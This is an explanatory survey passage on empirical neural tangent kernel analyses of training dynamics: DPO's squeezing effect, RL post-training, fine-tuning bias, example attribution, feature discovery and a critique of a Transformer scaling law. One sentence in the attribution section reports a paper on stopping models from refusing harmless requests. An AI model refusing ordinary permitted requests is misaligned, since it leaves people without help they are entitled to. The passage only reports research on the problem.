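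Δ log π(x) ≈ −η A(x) K(x, x₁) G(x₁)

In ordinary supervised training, G is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. K is the empirical NTK, which converts this error into changes in the logits for x. A converts these logit changes into changes in log-probability.

The formula holds for any single small step. To reason about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. A constant kernel is enough for this but isn't necessary, since the relative influences would stay the same if the kernel doubled for every pair of inputs. They tested the assumption on handwritten digits and on language models.

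They use the formula to propose an explanation for some hallucinations. Training on the answer to one question also raises the probability of that answer for a similar question, so the model may use facts from the first answer when answering the second question.

Ren and Sutherland's best-known result concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. In practice, both probabilities often fall. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on the logits lowers the probability of the last. The new probabilities are about 95.7%, 2.8%, 1.3% and 0.2%. The 6% answer loses more than half of its probability although the step didn't target it, and the top answer gains all the probability the others lose. Ren and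 Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

If the preferred answer was the one at 6%, the upward push on it has to overcome this loss. Pushing down the 90% answer instead would lower it to about 89% and raise all the others. Ren and Sutherland therefore suggest that DPO works better when the rejected answers come from the model itself, because those answers are more likely to have a high probability.

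The squeezing effect follows from softmax and occurs even in logistic regression, so it would still hold if the kernel approximation failed. Claims about which other questions a training example affects depend much more on the kernel.

### Reinforcement learning

Several groups have since extended this approach to reinforcement learning. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), includes a token-by-token version for GRPO, which compares several of the model's own answers to the same question. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also analyzes reinforcement learning with the empirical NTK.

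The one-step formula still works when a model trains on its own answers, but these answers change as the model does, so stable influence between fixed examples is not enough to predict a long training run. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's tests during fine-tuning, then treats it as "a reasonable hypothesis" that influences after pretraining resemble those during pretraining. Those tests don't support extending the assumption of stable influence to pretraining, because features change a great deal in that stage.

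### Fine-tuning that keeps learning features

Whether fine-tuning is lazy may also depend on how pretraining began. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study a linear network in which each input coordinate has its own hidden and output weights. They pretrain the network, reset its output weights and fine-tune it on a task that may use some of the same coordinates. Among the solutions that fit the new data, fine-tuning selects the one with the lowest total penalty, where each coordinate's penalty depends on what the network learned about it in pretraining.

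Their formula illustrates the size of this effect for a small initial scale of 0.001, equal weights in the two layers, and output weights reset to zero. The penalty for a new coefficient of 0.1 is then 0.0025 on a coordinate that had a coefficient of 1 in pretraining, and 0.18 on one that pretraining didn't use. The penalty therefore strongly favors reusing old features. For these features it is nearly quadratic, as in kernel regression, so the network tends to spread weight over many of them even if the new task requires only a few.

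If the hidden weights instead start about 14 times smaller than the output weights, the penalty ratio falls from about 70 to about 4. The network is still biased toward old features, but now also toward solutions that use few of them. Anguita and colleagues find that this combination generalizes better when the new task depends on a subset of the pretrained features. If the reset output weights are very large, fine-tuning is lazy and makes no use of pretraining.

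The same initial scales affected generalization in experiments with image networks and with Transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Anguita and colleagues did not test language models. Resetting the output weights is also more like fine-tuning with a new output layer than fine-tuning with a prompt.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

If the kernel stays constant, the fine-tuned output is the original output plus one contribution from each training example:

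f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ)

A developer who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer could rank the training examples by the size of αᵢK(x, xᵢ). But an example's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. If two examples are identical, each may contribute half of their combined amount, yet removing one changes nothing because the other then contributes all of it. Retraining without the example tests its effect directly.

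*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) measures an example's influence by training on it alone and observing how the outputs change. This is practical because fine-tuning on small datasets is fast, and the results can be used to check the kernel's predictions. The paper points out that the NTK forces influence to be symmetric, although logical inference often isn't. Learning that Rex is a dog should make a model more confident that Rex is an animal, but learning that Rex is an animal should raise its confidence that he is a dog much less. Softmax can make the changes in probability unequal even when the kernel is symmetric. Adam's sign kernel isn't symmetric, so an attribution method has to use the kernel that matches the optimizer.

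The full kernel is also too large to store for most language models. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that its memory grows with the square of the product of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. For 1,000 inputs and two classes, the kernel has 4 million entries. For 1,000 next-token predictions over a vocabulary of 50,000, it has 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Practical methods therefore use approximations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents a method meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Its analysis uses an approximate kernel and covers only the first token of each response. The first token may reveal a good deal about whether a model refuses, but much less about the content of a long answer.

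### Searching for learned features

The empirical NTK might also help researchers find out what a network has learned. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the "empirical NTK hypothesis" that kernel regression with the kernel from the end of training approximates the function the network has learned. According to the post, nobody knows in general when this is true. Vyas and colleagues found that such a regression was about as accurate as their image networks, which supports the hypothesis for those networks.

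If the kernel approximation holds, the kernel's leading eigenvectors should correspond to patterns that the network uses. A sudden drop in the eigenvalues (a "cliff" in the post) would then separate the important patterns from the rest.

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) checked this in two small networks whose features researchers already knew. One was a toy model that stores more features than it has hidden dimensions. The other had learned modular addition, which such networks perform with sine and cosine waves of particular frequencies. In both, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply, and the eigenvectors above the drop matched the known features. Kernels computed for single layers also indicated which layer held a feature. According to the LessWrong post, changes in the eigenvalues also tracked grokking in the modular addition network.

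The 2026 version of *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* extends the search to a one-layer Transformer and to Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model with 270 million parameters. In the Transformer, the frequencies depended on the random seed, so the method had to find the ones each network used. The test on Gemma is weaker because nobody has a complete list of its true features. Lin could check whether the leading eigenvectors matched interpretable features, but a feature can be interpretable without having much effect on the model's behavior. Changing the feature and measuring whether the output changes as predicted would be a stronger test.

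### A scaling law for nearly lazy Transformers

*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) proves a scaling law for Transformers whose kernels barely change during training. With N training sequences, the excess error (the error above the unavoidable minimum) first falls exponentially with the amount of computation C. Once C exceeds roughly N⁷, further progress requires more data, and the excess error falls in proportion to C^(−1/7).

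The exponent comes from how fast the required computation grows with the amount of data. Noise in N training sequences leaves an error of about 1/N. To reach that level, the theorem requires about N³ parameters and a training time of about N³, with up to N sequences processed per unit of time. Multiplying these gives a total computation of about N⁷. An amount of computation C can therefore make full use of about C^(1/7) sequences, which leaves an error of about C^(−1/7). Halving the error takes 2⁷, or 128, times the computation.

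The abstract describes the setting as "closely mirroring real-world conditions", but an appendix says that some cases "are not covered by our analysis", such as training that moves far from the initial weights because it uses μP or runs long enough. Yang adds that feature learning could improve on the C^(−1/7) rate.

Someone planning a pretraining run might still take the theorem as proof that halving the excess loss costs 128 times as much computation. The theorem's conditions rule this out:

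- Ten times as much data requires a thousand times as many parameters, whereas developers usually increase the two at similar rates.
- The width the proof requires grows with at least the cube of the number of sequences and the fifth power of their length. For OLMo 2's 4 trillion tokens, in sequences of 4,096, these factors alone give a width of about 10⁴², even after dividing by the square of the depth as the formula allows.
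- With 10²⁵ operations, the top of the range that Yang treats as practical, the N⁷ threshold allows only about 3,700 sequences, leaving aside constants and the noise level.
- The theorem concerns squared error and continuous-time gradient descent, not the loss and optimizer that language models normally use.

A real model might still train lazily at a much smaller width, but Yang's experiments don't test this. They include fine-tuning GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on short stories, and all use AdamW and cross-entropy. Yang presents them only as tests of the qualitative predictions. In one run of a 70-million-parameter model, improvement changed from roughly exponential to a power law, but the fitted exponent was 0.087 instead of 0.143. At that rate, halving the excess loss would take about 2,900 times the computation. Yang also acknowledges that any kernel regression analysis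 of this kind predicts the same two stages, so finding them is weak evidence about Transformers in particular.

The paper is inconsistent about the scope of one of its lower bounds, which limits how fast training can reduce the loss. One passage applies the bound to every gradient-based method, including those that learn features, while another restricts it to training near the initial weights. The proof treats the loss as a quadratic function with a nearly fixed kernel, so it supports only the restricted version.
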